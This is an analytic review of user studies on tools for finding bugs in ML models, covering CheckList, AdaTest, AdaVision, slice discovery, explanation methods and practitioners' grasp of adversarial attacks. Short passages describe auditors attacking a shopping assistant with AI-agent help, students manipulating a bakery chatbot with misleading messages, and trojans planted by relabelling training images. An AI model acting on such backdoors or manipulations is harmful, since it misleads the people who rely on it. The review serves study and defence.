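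The session comes close to an application-grounded evaluation, since real developers tested their own product and judged the bugs worth fixing. It shows that people using CheckList can find bugs in five hours that a mature testing process missed. But we can't tell how many they would have found in the same time with their usual methods, or just by thinking hard about what might go wrong. The session is also weak evidence about the software's usability, because the researchers helped the team implement its tests. And Ribeiro worked at Microsoft Research, so the team was trying a colleague's method.

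Another group at Microsoft later used CheckList with less help and had a harder time. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked five annotators to write templates for testing a detector of offensive content. The annotators wrote five to seven templates in an hour, and a full set took between half a day and two days. They found it difficult to start from scratch, partly because they couldn't see immediately whether a template made the model fail.

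The same model's average failure rate also ranged from 20% to 38% across the five sets. A team with only one annotator could have judged its detector to be much better or worse, depending on whom it asked. The study had no group without CheckList, so it doesn't measure the method's benefit, but it shows how much the results depend on the tester's imagination.

### AdaTest: a language model writes the tests

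*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model to write most of the tests. The tester starts with a few tests on one topic, and GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones. The software runs them through the system under test and lists the most likely failures first. The tester reads the top few, rejects the invalid ones and keeps the good ones, which serve as examples for the next round.

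This lets people start from tests the system passes and work towards failures. One participant began with "This is not good", and a sentiment model gave it no chance of being positive. The participant went on to try "I didn't think the pizza was any good", which the model rated 0.28 positive, and later "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it wrongly rated 0.94 positive.

Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing used both AdaTest and CheckList to test a commercial sentiment classifier and the auto-completions of GPT-2, an early language model. They had eight minutes per task and started each with four tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and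 the difference was a single test.

Ribeiro and Lundberg built a matching web interface for CheckList that showed the model's answers immediately, so a clumsier display doesn't explain the fivefold difference. But the researchers also chose the topics, which left little use for the list of capabilities that had helped people most in the earlier study. The comparison therefore mainly measured how quickly people could write variations. It is good evidence that a language model speeds up that part of the work, but much weaker evidence about whether AdaTest would beat a list of capabilities when testers have to decide for themselves what to test.

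Another 24 people with no technical background tested a system that flags toxic comments. Half called themselves progressive and half conservative, and they looked for harmless political statements that the system flagged. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote statements themselves in an interface that updated the system's result at every keystroke.

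However, everyone wrote statements by hand for five minutes before using AdaTest for ten, so they had already learned something about the system. Ribeiro and Lundberg used the improvement between each person's first and second topics to estimate that this learning could account for a factor of at most about 2.5. Even then, people would still be about four times as productive with AdaTest as by hand.

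They also asked six other people whether they could imagine appropriately posting the statements that represented their own side. Statements passed twice as often when the tester belonged to that side as when the tester was only pretending to. A raw count of failures would not have shown this difference in quality.

The paper also describes a team building a model to spot tasks in emails, which had already tried to find and fix the model's bugs with CheckList and GPT-3. In an hour with AdaTest, two members found many new bugs, including some they thought they had fixed. One of them then spent about three hours on repairs. On two new datasets, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 77, compared with 66 after the team's earlier efforts. This result links the tool to a better model, which a count of failures alone would not show, although nobody spent another three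 hours on the old approach for comparison.

### AdaVision: a search through five billion images

AdaVision applies the same idea to image models. Because Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, let it search a collection of about five billion images from the web, it doesn't have to generate anything. A search for failures on stop signs would go like this:

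1. The tester types "stop sign". CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as points in the same space, finds the images closest to the text.
2. The software runs the model under test on these images, and the tester marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.
3. The software picks up to three of the marked images, preferring failures, and searches for images that resemble both them and the text.
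4. Two small classifiers, trained on the tester's marks, put likely failures first and likely off-topic images last. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat.
5. Once the tester has enough failures, GPT-3 suggests new topics, using the most failure-prone earlier ones as examples.

In step 3, the chance of picking an image is proportional to $w_i = 1 - y_i s_i$. Here $y_i$ is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and $s_i$ is the model's confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the tester has marked two failures, with confidence 0.9 and 0.4, and two passes with the same confidence values. Their weights are 1.9, 1.4, 0.1 and 0.6, so the failure with confidence 0.9 has a 47.5% chance of being picked, compared with 2.5% for the pass with the same confidence.

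The software then blends the chosen images into one point $q_I$ and combines it with the text's point $q_T$:

$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_I + \frac{\sin(\lambda\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,q_T$$

The angle between the two points is $\theta$, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The search mostly follows the words "stop sign" when $\lambda$ is near 1 and the earlier failures when it is near 0. If those failures showed snow, the next images would tend to show snowy stop signs, even if the tester hadn't thought of snow.

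The user study had 40 participants who had taken a graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Sixteen tested an image classifier, sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector, and eight tested a model that writes captions. Each person did one round with AdaVision and one with a version that had text search but no adaptive search, predicted verdicts or topic suggestions. Each round lasted 15 or 20 minutes. The object or location changed between rounds, and the researchers randomised the order. Some people testing the detector found that it missed stop signs partly covered in snow.

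With the full tool, people found nearly twice as many failures. The effect size ($d$) was 0.588 for the classifier, 0.882 for the detector and 0.967 for captions, and all three differences were statistically significant. The published test statistics imply that each effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of individual gains. The effect sizes are therefore comparable with those from between-subjects studies only if participants' scores in the two conditions correlate at about 0.5.

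| | Full AdaVision | Text search only |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one bug | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Found two or more bugs | 12 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Average difficulty of finding bugs, from 1 to 5 | 3.05 | 4.10 |

### More failures are not always more bugs

AdaTest and AdaVision both use known failures to find similar ones, so they can easily give a tester many examples of one bug. Gao and colleagues told participants to switch topics once they had found 8 failures in a topic for the detector, or 10 for the other models, so that they couldn't raise their totals by staying with one productive topic.

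The study used the same threshold to define a bug, which probably favours the full tool. Suppose someone using text search notices after five failures that the detector misses snowy stop signs, but runs out of time before finding eight. She could tell the developers about the bug, but the study would not count it. The adaptive search is especially good at reaching eight once a few failures are known. So the 12-to-1 difference shows how quickly people could document bugs, and may exaggerate the difference in how many they noticed.

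Participants also decided for themselves what counted as a failure. In the AdaVision round they could see the software's predicted verdicts, which may have influenced some borderline decisions. The instructions defined failures narrowly, with examples, so there were probably few borderline cases.

There is better evidence that the bugs were real. Gao and colleagues retested 30 topics found with AdaVision, some of them by one of the researchers, for a comparison with DOMINO, an automatic error-grouping algorithm. The classifier failed on 28.5% of new images from these topics, compared with 1.3% of ordinary photographs of the same objects. After it was retrained on 600 images from the topics, its accuracy on further images from them rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss on the standard test set. Retraining on 600 ordinary images of the same objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the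 improvement did not require images from the bug topics.

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Weaver, a tool that uses a language model to suggest concepts worth testing, but found that it did not help people find more failures. Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT recognises people's opinions on feminism and climate change, once with Weaver and once without. Both times, they also had a re-implementation of AdaTest to suggest test cases. They identified 57.6% more concepts with Weaver, but found about 11 failing tests in 25 minutes either way.

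This seems to conflict with the CheckList study, in which suggestions about what to test more than doubled the number of bugs people found. The difference may be due to the baselines, because people without the suggestions in the CheckList study had no help, while Weaver's comparison group already had a language model supplying test cases. Weaver's participants also spent the last five minutes of each round listing concepts, which they had no time left to test. Yang and colleagues expect that in longer sessions people without Weaver would run out of ideas and find fewer bugs. That is plausible but untested. Eleven failures could also come from one bug or from eleven, so the study doesn't show whether Weaver's users found a greater variety of bugs.

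### Weak baselines and inventors' own tests

The AdaVision and Weaver studies compared each tool with a version of itself with some parts removed, not with engineers' usual methods. The unaided group in the CheckList study was meant to represent current practice, but engineers at a company would also have had logs, customer complaints and their own analysis scripts. In the AdaVision study, 84.6% of respondents said they could not have found the bugs with the error-analysis tools available to them. The study did not test this, and programmers in METR's trial made similar estimates that turned out to be wrong.

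The three main studies also come from overlapping teams. Marco Tulio Ribeiro is an author of all three, and Tongshuang Wu worked on CheckList and Weaver. There seems to be no direct replication by an unconnected group. AdaVision's participants could easily guess which version the researchers hoped would win, because the other version had features removed. This is more likely to bias their difficulty ratings than their failure counts, since wanting to please the researchers doesn't affect whether a classifier gets an image wrong.

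None of the three studies gave people a system without bugs, so they can't show how often a tool leads someone to report a bug that doesn't exist. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), a study from a neighbouring field, tested whether diagnostic messages help people find faults in workflows that chain generative AI programs together. Four of the 12 workflows were valid, so the 10 participants also had to recognise when nothing needed repair. The faults were mistakes in connecting programs rather than failures of a model, but studies of robustness tools could measure false reports in the same way, by including systems without bugs.

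### Newer studies

The systems in the three main studies are years old, and a current language model probably wouldn't confuse "before 10pm" with "after 10pm". As simple failures become rarer, people without tools may find none in a short session, which would make a ratio such as "five times as many" unstable or meaningless. The language models that suggest tests have also improved. The older studies are still useful evidence about which kinds of help matter, but the ratios they report may not apply to today's systems.

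Recent studies mostly concern generative models, and not all of them allow a clean comparison between working with a tool and working without one. In *WeAudit* (2025), ordinary users looked for harmful output from image generators and submitted 164 reports. Of these, 74% compared the results of different prompts, which suggests that the tool's side-by-side view was useful. However, everyone used the tool, so the study can't show whether they found more failures with it than they would have without it.

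In *Vipera* (2025), 24 participants each audited image generators with three systems, including cut-down versions of the tool. The paper argues against counterbalancing the order of the systems, because people who have seen the full tool might judge a simpler one by what it lacks. That concern is reasonable for ratings, but a fixed order is risky for counts of what people find, since participants could reuse their prompts and had more practice by the last system.

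*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons. Its 71 auditors tried to make a shopping assistant produce harmful or misleading answers, both with help from AI agents and using the same workflow without them. On average, 4.0% of attacks succeeded without the agents and 14.2% with them. Auditors also tried a broader range of attacks with the agents, though the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. The agents also flagged possible failures and drafted the reports, and auditors often accepted both with little change.

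## Do people draw correct conclusions from a tool's output?

People often draw wrong conclusions from a testing tool's output, even when the output looks clear. In the most direct experiment, only about half of the bugs that participants described were real by the study's standard. These mistakes matter because teams act on the descriptions. An engineer who concludes that her detector misses stop signs in snow may send a team to photograph snowy junctions or delay the release in cold regions. If the detector works as well in snow as in other conditions, she has wasted the effort, and retraining on the new photographs could even make the detector worse at recognizing other signs.

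### From a group of errors to a description

Researchers call automatic error grouping "slice discovery". A slice discovery algorithm takes a trained model and a set of labelled images, and returns slices, which are groups of images that should resemble one another and contain many model errors. Each slice is only a set of images, so a person has to work out and describe what its images have in common.

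*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested two of these algorithms, DOMINO and PlaneSpot. Both represent each image as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar images, and cluster the images using these numbers and information about the tested model's errors. DOMINO gets its numbers from CLIP, the model that AdaVision uses for its image search. It returns the clusters in which the tested model's predictions differ most from the correct labels. PlaneSpot gets its numbers from inside the tested model and adds that model's confidence. It ranks clusters by their error rate times their number of errors, which favours large clusters. For example, a cluster of 50 images with 30 errors scores 18 (0.6 × 30), while a cluster of 10 images with 9 errors scores 8.1 (0.9 × 9).

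Suppose the engineer looks at a slice and writes "stop signs in snow". This is a hypothesis about the detector, and Johnson and colleagues test it by calculating a performance gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f, \Phi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{I}(f(x)=y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi}\mathbb{I}(f(x)=y)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $D$ contains all the images of stop signs, and $\Phi$ contains those that match the description. The first term is the model's average accuracy and the second is its accuracy on the described group. In the study, a hypothesis counts as correct if the gap is more than 20 percentage points. If the detector finds 70% of all stop signs but only 33% of those in snow, the gap is 37 points and the hypothesis is correct. If it finds 55% of those in snow, the gap is 15 points and the hypothesis counts as wrong, even though the detector does worse in snow.

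### Which slices led to correct descriptions

The 15 participants were computer-science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. They examined a model that detects everyday objects in photographs. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), the researchers took four slices from each algorithm and assembled four more from randomly chosen errors as a baseline. Each participant described 12 of the resulting 60 slices. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

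For each slice, participants saw 20 images with the errors marked. They wrote one description that matched as many images as possible, selected the images it matched, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. They did not know which method had produced the slice.

To test a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers needed more photographs that matched it. They used CLIP to rank the giraffe photographs by similarity to the description, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing which algorithm the hypothesis came from. They found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

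The table shows the share of correct hypotheses under three ways of measuring the gap.

| Source of the slice | Main method | Compared with all photographs of the object | Different image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| DOMINO | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All slices | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The main method compares the described group with the 100 photographs that CLIP ranks closest to a plain phrase like "a photo of broccoli". These photographs are unusually easy for the model, which found the broccoli in 88% of them but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs, perhaps because CLIP favours clear views. Johnson and colleagues chose this comparison because CLIP probably favours clear views in the described group too. The second method compares the group with all photographs of the object, which makes the test stricter. The third also does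 this, but searches for photographs that fit the description better than they fit the plain phrase, and these tend to be harder for the model.

DOMINO ranks above PlaneSpot, and PlaneSpot above random errors, whichever method is used. The overall share of correct hypotheses is much less certain, ranging from 37% to 68%. Only DOMINO differed significantly from the baseline. The published tests probably understate the uncertainty, because they appear to treat every hypothesis as an independent observation even though the hypotheses came from only 15 people. Favouritism is unlikely to explain DOMINO's lead, because Johnson and colleagues had themselves introduced PlaneSpot.

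In the baseline, participants looked at random errors without an algorithm's help and were right about a third of the time. DOMINO roughly doubled that rate. However, engineers can look at more than 20 errors and know their data better, so an algorithm might help them less.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Earlier evaluations often judged a slice by its coherence, meaning whether one description fits most of its images. By this measure, the two algorithms did about equally well. Participants' descriptions fitted an average of 12.9 of the 20 images for DOMINO and 12.8 for PlaneSpot, compared with 8.8 for random errors. Participants also found both algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors. These measures alone would not have revealed the difference between 73% and 49% correct.

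Coherence did not predict correctness for individual hypotheses either. Among the hypotheses from the two algorithms, the correlation between the number of images matching the description and the performance gap was 0.08. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all of these hypotheses. Because there were fewer than 90 hypotheses, the data are also compatible with a correlation of up to about 0.3. Coherence may therefore help a little, but it is a poor substitute for testing the hypothesis.

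An invented example shows how a coherent slice can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of stop signs and the detector finds 700 of the signs. Pedestrians appear in 200 of the photographs, and the detector finds 140 of those signs, which is also 70%. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors might return 18 of the missed signs with pedestrians and 2 of the signs that the detector found:

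| Photographs with pedestrians | Number | Signs found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the slice | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| In the whole test set | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The description "stop signs with pedestrians" fits every image in the slice, and the detector fails on nearly all of them. The performance gap can still be zero, as it is here, because the slice contains selected errors instead of a fair sample of photographs with pedestrians. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people this way because their developers designed them to return groups with many errors, but the study did not test this directly.

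The instructions may also have weakened the link between coherence and correctness. Participants had to write descriptions that fitted as many images as possible, which favoured broad descriptions. "Broccoli with other food" would fit more images than "broccoli on pizza", but if pizza causes the problem, the broader group would have a smaller gap.

People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, and for 30% all three descriptions differed. The test for equivalence was lenient, because only one of two annotators had to judge two descriptions equivalent. If both had needed to agree, at most 8 of the 40 slices (20%) could have had three equivalent descriptions. Some disagreement could be useful, since a team can test several explanations of one slice. But an engineer working alone will usually come up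 with only one explanation, and a colleague might have come up with a different one.

### Hypotheses from users' reports

Deblinder, a tool for developers, starts with people's written descriptions of errors instead of unlabelled groups of images. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera, Druck and colleagues asked crowd workers to look at a model's errors and describe why they thought each had happened. The workers wrote 163 reports on the model, which detects whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. One worker blamed an error on the glasses being rimless and reflective.

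Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and arranges them on a map, with related phrases close together and frequent ones in larger type. A developer who notices "thin", "transparent" and "rims" near each other can open those reports and save them as evidence for a hypothesis about clear frames.

The developer can then test the hypothesis in two ways. First, they can find new photographs of people with clear frames and check how often the model is right. This is necessary because the reports only cover errors, and the model may handle most clear frames correctly. Second, they can edit a photograph, for instance by darkening the frames, and see whether the model's answer changes. Editing can separate causes that occur together. If the people with clear frames also wore their glasses low on the face, new photographs might show that the model does badly on them without showing which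 feature is responsible.

Ten practitioners with at least three years of machine learning experience tried Deblinder for up to an hour while thinking aloud. Eight were doctoral students and two were software developers. They found similar problems. Seven formed a hypothesis about thin, clear or missing rims, five about dark or tinted lenses, and four about covered eyes.

This agreement isn't comparable to the apparently much lower agreement in Johnson and colleagues' study, because the practitioners using Deblinder all saw the same reports, already in words, with the most frequent phrases in large type. Their agreement shows that Deblinder conveys what the crowd workers wrote most often, but it is weaker evidence that the workers were right about why the model failed. The study also had no comparison condition, so it can't show that practitioners found more real bugs with Deblinder than they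 would have by looking through the errors themselves.

The sessions were still useful for finding misunderstandings. Two participants initially misread the reports. One thought other developers had written them as hypotheses. The other didn't realise they covered only misclassified images, a mistake that could easily lead someone to overestimate how often the model fails. Three participants were unsure how specific to make a hypothesis, such as whether to write "face is obstructed" or "hair is covering their face". Cabrera and colleagues expect less confusion about the reports when developers collect their own.

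A separate experiment tested whether the participants' hypotheses could help improve the model. The researchers retrained it with 673 additional photographs of clear glasses and covered faces, the problems participants had named most often. At almost every size of the original training set, this model did better than one retrained with 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses, though the benefit shrank as the original training set grew. The result suggests that the hypotheses helped identify useful training data. But the new photographs covered several hypotheses at once, so the improvement doesn't show that each one was correct. Difficult photographs may also improve a model more than ordinary ones do, even if the model wasn't failing on that group.

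### Explanation tools used for debugging

Explanation tools indicate what a model's answers depend on. A heat map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Researchers often present such tools as a way to find bugs, and several experiments have tested whether people can use them for this.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a fault that makes a model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the input. For one trojan, they relabelled some training photographs containing a fork as "cicada", so the classifier learned to associate forks with cicadas. They then used nine tools to generate or assemble images that push the classifier towards a chosen answer. If a tool works well, the images it produces for "cicada" should look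 like forks.

The researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For every trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools beat guessing, but no single tool helped people identify the trigger more than half the time. The group that saw every tool's images did best, though its lead was not statistically significant. None of the tools worked for trojans triggered by an overall visual style, such as wood grain.

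Choosing from eight options is easier than describing a bug from scratch, and planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so people might do even worse with natural bugs. However, an engineer would test guesses on the classifier, which participants could not do. Casper and colleagues also gave the test to CLIP, which did worse than people, so CLIP is a poor replacement for human participants in such a study. A newer model might do better.

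Testers have a harder task when they don't know what kind of fault to expect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined models that rely on spurious signals, which are features linked to the right answer in the training data but irrelevant to the task. In one computational test, a model that estimates bone age from X-rays had learned to rely on a hospital tag in the image. The user study used a dog-breed classifier and had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants were warned about possible spurious signals.

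Participants saw either the model's predictions alone or the predictions with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces a heat map. TCAV scores how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as a tag or floppy ears. The third method lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Participants rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

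| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods were effective without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the faulty models. The median ratings suggest that SmoothGrad and TCAV helped slightly. Without a warning, people who used either method gave the faulty model a 3 and the sound one a 4, while people without explanations gave both a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so that rating would not necessarily stop a release. People who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, which suggests general caution more than an ability to recognise the fault. With a warning, only TCAV users rated the faulty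 model below the midpoint.

A warning matters because these methods are better at testing a suspicion than at raising one. A heat map can show that the bone-age model relies on the hospital tag only if the tester opens an X-ray with a tag and asks about the age group linked to it. TCAV tests only the concepts the tester supplies, so a tester who has never thought of tags won't include them. Heat maps can also cause false alarms. In the computed tests, they highlighted the tag to some extent even when the model didn't rely on it. The methods were unreliable for a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

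In contrast to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective*, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, based on a computed measure, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals. A computed measure can show that an explanation contains information about a fault, but not that people notice or use it. According to a peer review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, participants in an earlier experiment by Adebayo and colleagues relied mainly on the model's wrong predictions and not on unexpected explanations.

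Practitioners may do better when they can combine several kinds of explanation. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) built an interface with heat maps, text explanations, performance figures and ways to search the data. Eighteen practitioners used it to examine an image classifier, and two-thirds of them identified bugs. In the study's example, a classifier of bird species might recognise a Gila woodpecker by the cactus it is sitting on. A tester can open one such image, suspect the cactus, then check whether the classifier also relies on it in other images.

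The study was designed to explore how practitioners use explanations, so it doesn't show how many would have found the bugs without them. Explanations also led some participants to the wrong bug through confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what they already believe. Balayn and colleagues call for more interactive tools, and *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) examines how interactivity could improve explanations of computer-vision models. Interactive tools make it easier to check a guess, but also to keep looking until something seems to support it.

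### Checking a hypothesis immediately

Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should let people test a hypothesis as soon as they have written it. Several of their participants wanted to see more than 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Many existing tools retrieve images similar to those that already support the hypothesis, which may reinforce a mistake. Johnson and colleagues suggest retrieving counter-examples instead, but they have not tested whether this helps.

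The evidence that immediate checks help is indirect. All ten Deblinder users found it useful to test hypotheses on additional images, and one started with general hypotheses and made them more specific when the tests didn't confirm them. But nobody measured whether the checks made the final hypotheses more accurate. AdaVision also lets people try a description on new images immediately, and its researchers found that bugs discovered with it had higher failure rates than those from DOMINO. That result is encouraging, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so the checking may not be the reason.

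AdaVision's search is also biased, because putting likely failures first can make a small problem look large. Showing only counter-examples would create the opposite error. Suppose the detector finds only 33% of stop signs in snow. In 60 photographs of such signs, it would succeed on about 20. If the tool shows the engineer those 20 first, she may abandon a correct hypothesis. It would be better to show a random sample of matching photographs alongside photographs without snow for comparison. Counter-examples would still help the engineer see what the description has left out.

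A fair sample is hard to obtain. Johnson and colleagues compared two ways of searching for photographs that matched five hypotheses. On the photographs that did match, the model's accuracy was 47% with one search method and 30% with the other. If its average accuracy were 60%, the gaps would be 13 and 30 points, so the same hypotheses would fail the 20-point test with the first method and pass it with the second. An automatic check could therefore give the engineer a clear but wrong result.

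Rare conditions are even harder to check. Johnson and colleagues could not test about a quarter of their hypotheses because they found too few matching photographs. If the engineer suspects that her detector misses stop signs with snow on the upper half, she may have to wait until winter to photograph such signs.

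## Can practitioners use robustness-testing methods in their own work?

Some probably can, but there is little evidence, especially for attack libraries. Interviews have found that many practitioners know little about attacks on their models, and that organisations that worry about attacks often give nobody the time to deal with them. The few usability tests of robustness tools mostly involve students. The students quickly learn what an attack does and can run a ready-made one within minutes, but they need much longer to add a new one. None of these tests had practitioners examine a model from their own work. The clearest evidence about using a technically strong testing tool comes from studies of fuzzers, which test ordinary software. Only about a third of the students who tried them finished every task.

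A team may not use a method because it has never heard of the problem, has little to gain from testing, or can't get the tool to work. Suppose that 50 of 100 teams know about attacks, 20 of those have time to test for them, and 7 of those get an attack library running. An easier library that all 20 could run would almost triple the number of teams that test, but the other 80 still wouldn't. A usability study measures only whether teams can get the tool to work, so a tool can do well in one and still have few users.

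### What practitioners know about attacks

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for about 40 minutes each. Participants described one of their machine-learning projects, drew its workflow and discussed possible security threats. The interviewers showed them examples of attacks only at the end, so the earlier answers reflect what participants thought of unprompted.

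Nine of the 14 participants who returned a questionnaire had doctorates, and a short test confirmed that the participants knew machine learning. But they were familiar with few of the attacks, and many confused attacks on models with other security problems. For example, someone might start a sentence by talking about inputs altered to fool a model and end it by talking about cryptographic keys. An engineer who believes that encryption protects a stop-sign detector from stickers placed on signs has no reason to test the detector with an attack library.

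The interview participants also described whole workflows with several components, whereas research on attacks mostly considers a single model. An attack library might show that a slightly altered image fools the detector, but the carmaker's engineer also needs to know whether such an image could reach the detector through the camera, and whether the software that follows a sign from frame to frame would correct the error. If the library can't help with that, she may reasonably consider its result incomplete. More training for her wouldn't fix this, because it is a shortcoming of the tool rather than a mistake on her part.

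These 15 people can't represent the industry. About half were managers, and all came from companies with fewer than 200 employees because two large multinationals refused to take part after internal risk assessments. Larger companies may have security specialists who know the attacks well.

For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and found that those with a background in security worried more about attacks on models. They found no such link for a background in machine learning, and concluded that machine-learning courses should teach security.

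That recommendation is sensible, but the survey supports it only weakly. The two tests for security backgrounds gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine-learning backgrounds gave 0.056 and 0.101. The gap between 0.035 and 0.056 is too small to show that one kind of background matters and the other doesn't. The paper lists six such tests, so a simple correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, and only the result for a privacy background meets that threshold. Kakkad and colleagues also recruited some participants at a cybersecurity conference. At least one published figure can't be right, since 95% of 12 people is 11.4.

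In their other study, 15 students attempted two security puzzles, with 15 minutes for each. In the harder one, they had to feed a bakery's chatbot misleading messages until it confused one product with another. Afterwards, more students saw machine learning and security as connected. The puzzles might raise awareness, but the students did not use a robustness-testing tool or test a system of their own.

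### Why awareness is not enough

Organisations can recognise a threat and still do little about it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports on interviews with 28 organisations, all of which said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to work on attacks against models. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against such attacks, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to handle the problem. These interviews are more than six years old, and awareness has probably grown since. They still give good reason to distrust surveys that measure only concern, since organisations may call a problem important without assigning anyone to it.

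*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a later survey of 139 practitioners, gives more direct evidence about incentives. It found that organisations had more defences if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. This makes sense, because defences cost money whether or not an attack comes. Having defences could also partly explain the reported exposure, since an organisation that monitors its models will notice more attacks. Practitioners who already knew about machine-learning security perceived the threats differently, so awareness matters too.

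The most detailed account of the obstacles is *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 21 practitioners. The paper reports that missing knowledge, the usual explanation for the lack of defences, was only one of several problems. Institutions gave practitioners little motivation and few educational resources. Practitioners couldn't adequately assess the risk to their own systems, and their organisations' structures and goals favoured other work.

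A manager may refuse to pay for robustness testing until someone shows that the model is at risk, which is hard to do without testing. A cheap tool that gives a rough answer in an afternoon could provide that initial evidence, even if it misses many failures and would therefore rank low on a technical benchmark.

The interviews can't show how many teams each obstacle stops. They also deal with deliberate attacks, and Mink and colleagues asked about defences, which a team can lack even if it tests regularly. I expect awareness to be a smaller obstacle for natural changes. A carmaker's engineers already know about snow, for example, but may still lack the time or tools to test for it.

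### Learning what an attack does

AdvEx is an interactive display that teaches people how attacks on image classifiers work. *Panda or not Panda?*, by You, Tse and Zhao (2023), describes the tool and tests it with beginners. The study used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), one of the simplest attacks:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $L$ measures the model's error, and $\nabla_x L$ shows how the error changes with each pixel. The attack moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error. If $\varepsilon$ is 8 brightness levels, a pixel at 120 becomes 128 when brightening it increases the error and 112 when darkening it does.

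In AdvEx, the learner sets $\varepsilon$ with a slider and sees how the accuracy of two models changes. A map shows each image as a dot, and images that the model represents similarly appear close together. The dots move and change colour as the attack grows stronger. Clicking on a dot shows the original image, the added noise and the model's confidence in each answer.

In a study by You et al., twelve people who knew some machine learning but little about attacks took a quiz, used AdvEx for up to 30 minutes, and took a longer quiz. Two were excluded because they had failed too many of the basic questions. The other ten spent an average of 16 minutes with the tool. Their score on material that AdvEx teaches rose from 50% to 93%, while their score on basic machine learning stayed about the same (85% before, 82.5% after). The later quiz included ten new questions, but participants also improved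 significantly on the repeated questions.

Participants clearly learned something, but the study had no comparison condition, so we can't tell how much of this came from the interactive display. AdvEx also contains written explanations, and reading a good article for 16 minutes might have taught them nearly as much. You et al. decided against a comparison because existing teaching tools do much less or serve another purpose, and because they designed AdvEx to supplement ordinary teaching. These are reasons not to compare AdvEx with another tool, but the study could still have compared it with its own text alone.

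Seven experts, most of whom had taught the subject, also tried AdvEx and praised it. But they found that once an attack is running, it is hard to tell which images the model misclassified from the start and which it misclassified because of the attack. In real testing, an engineer could easily blame the attack for ordinary errors. The display can also show at most 12 classes at once, fewer than most traffic-sign classifiers have.

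A high quiz score doesn't show that someone can test a model. Participants worked with a prepared dataset and ready-made attacks, so they never had to connect the tool to their own model or decide how large a change to allow. One participant, a programmer, said he wanted to write code himself. AdvEx could help with the awareness problem, but the study provides little evidence about the later steps.

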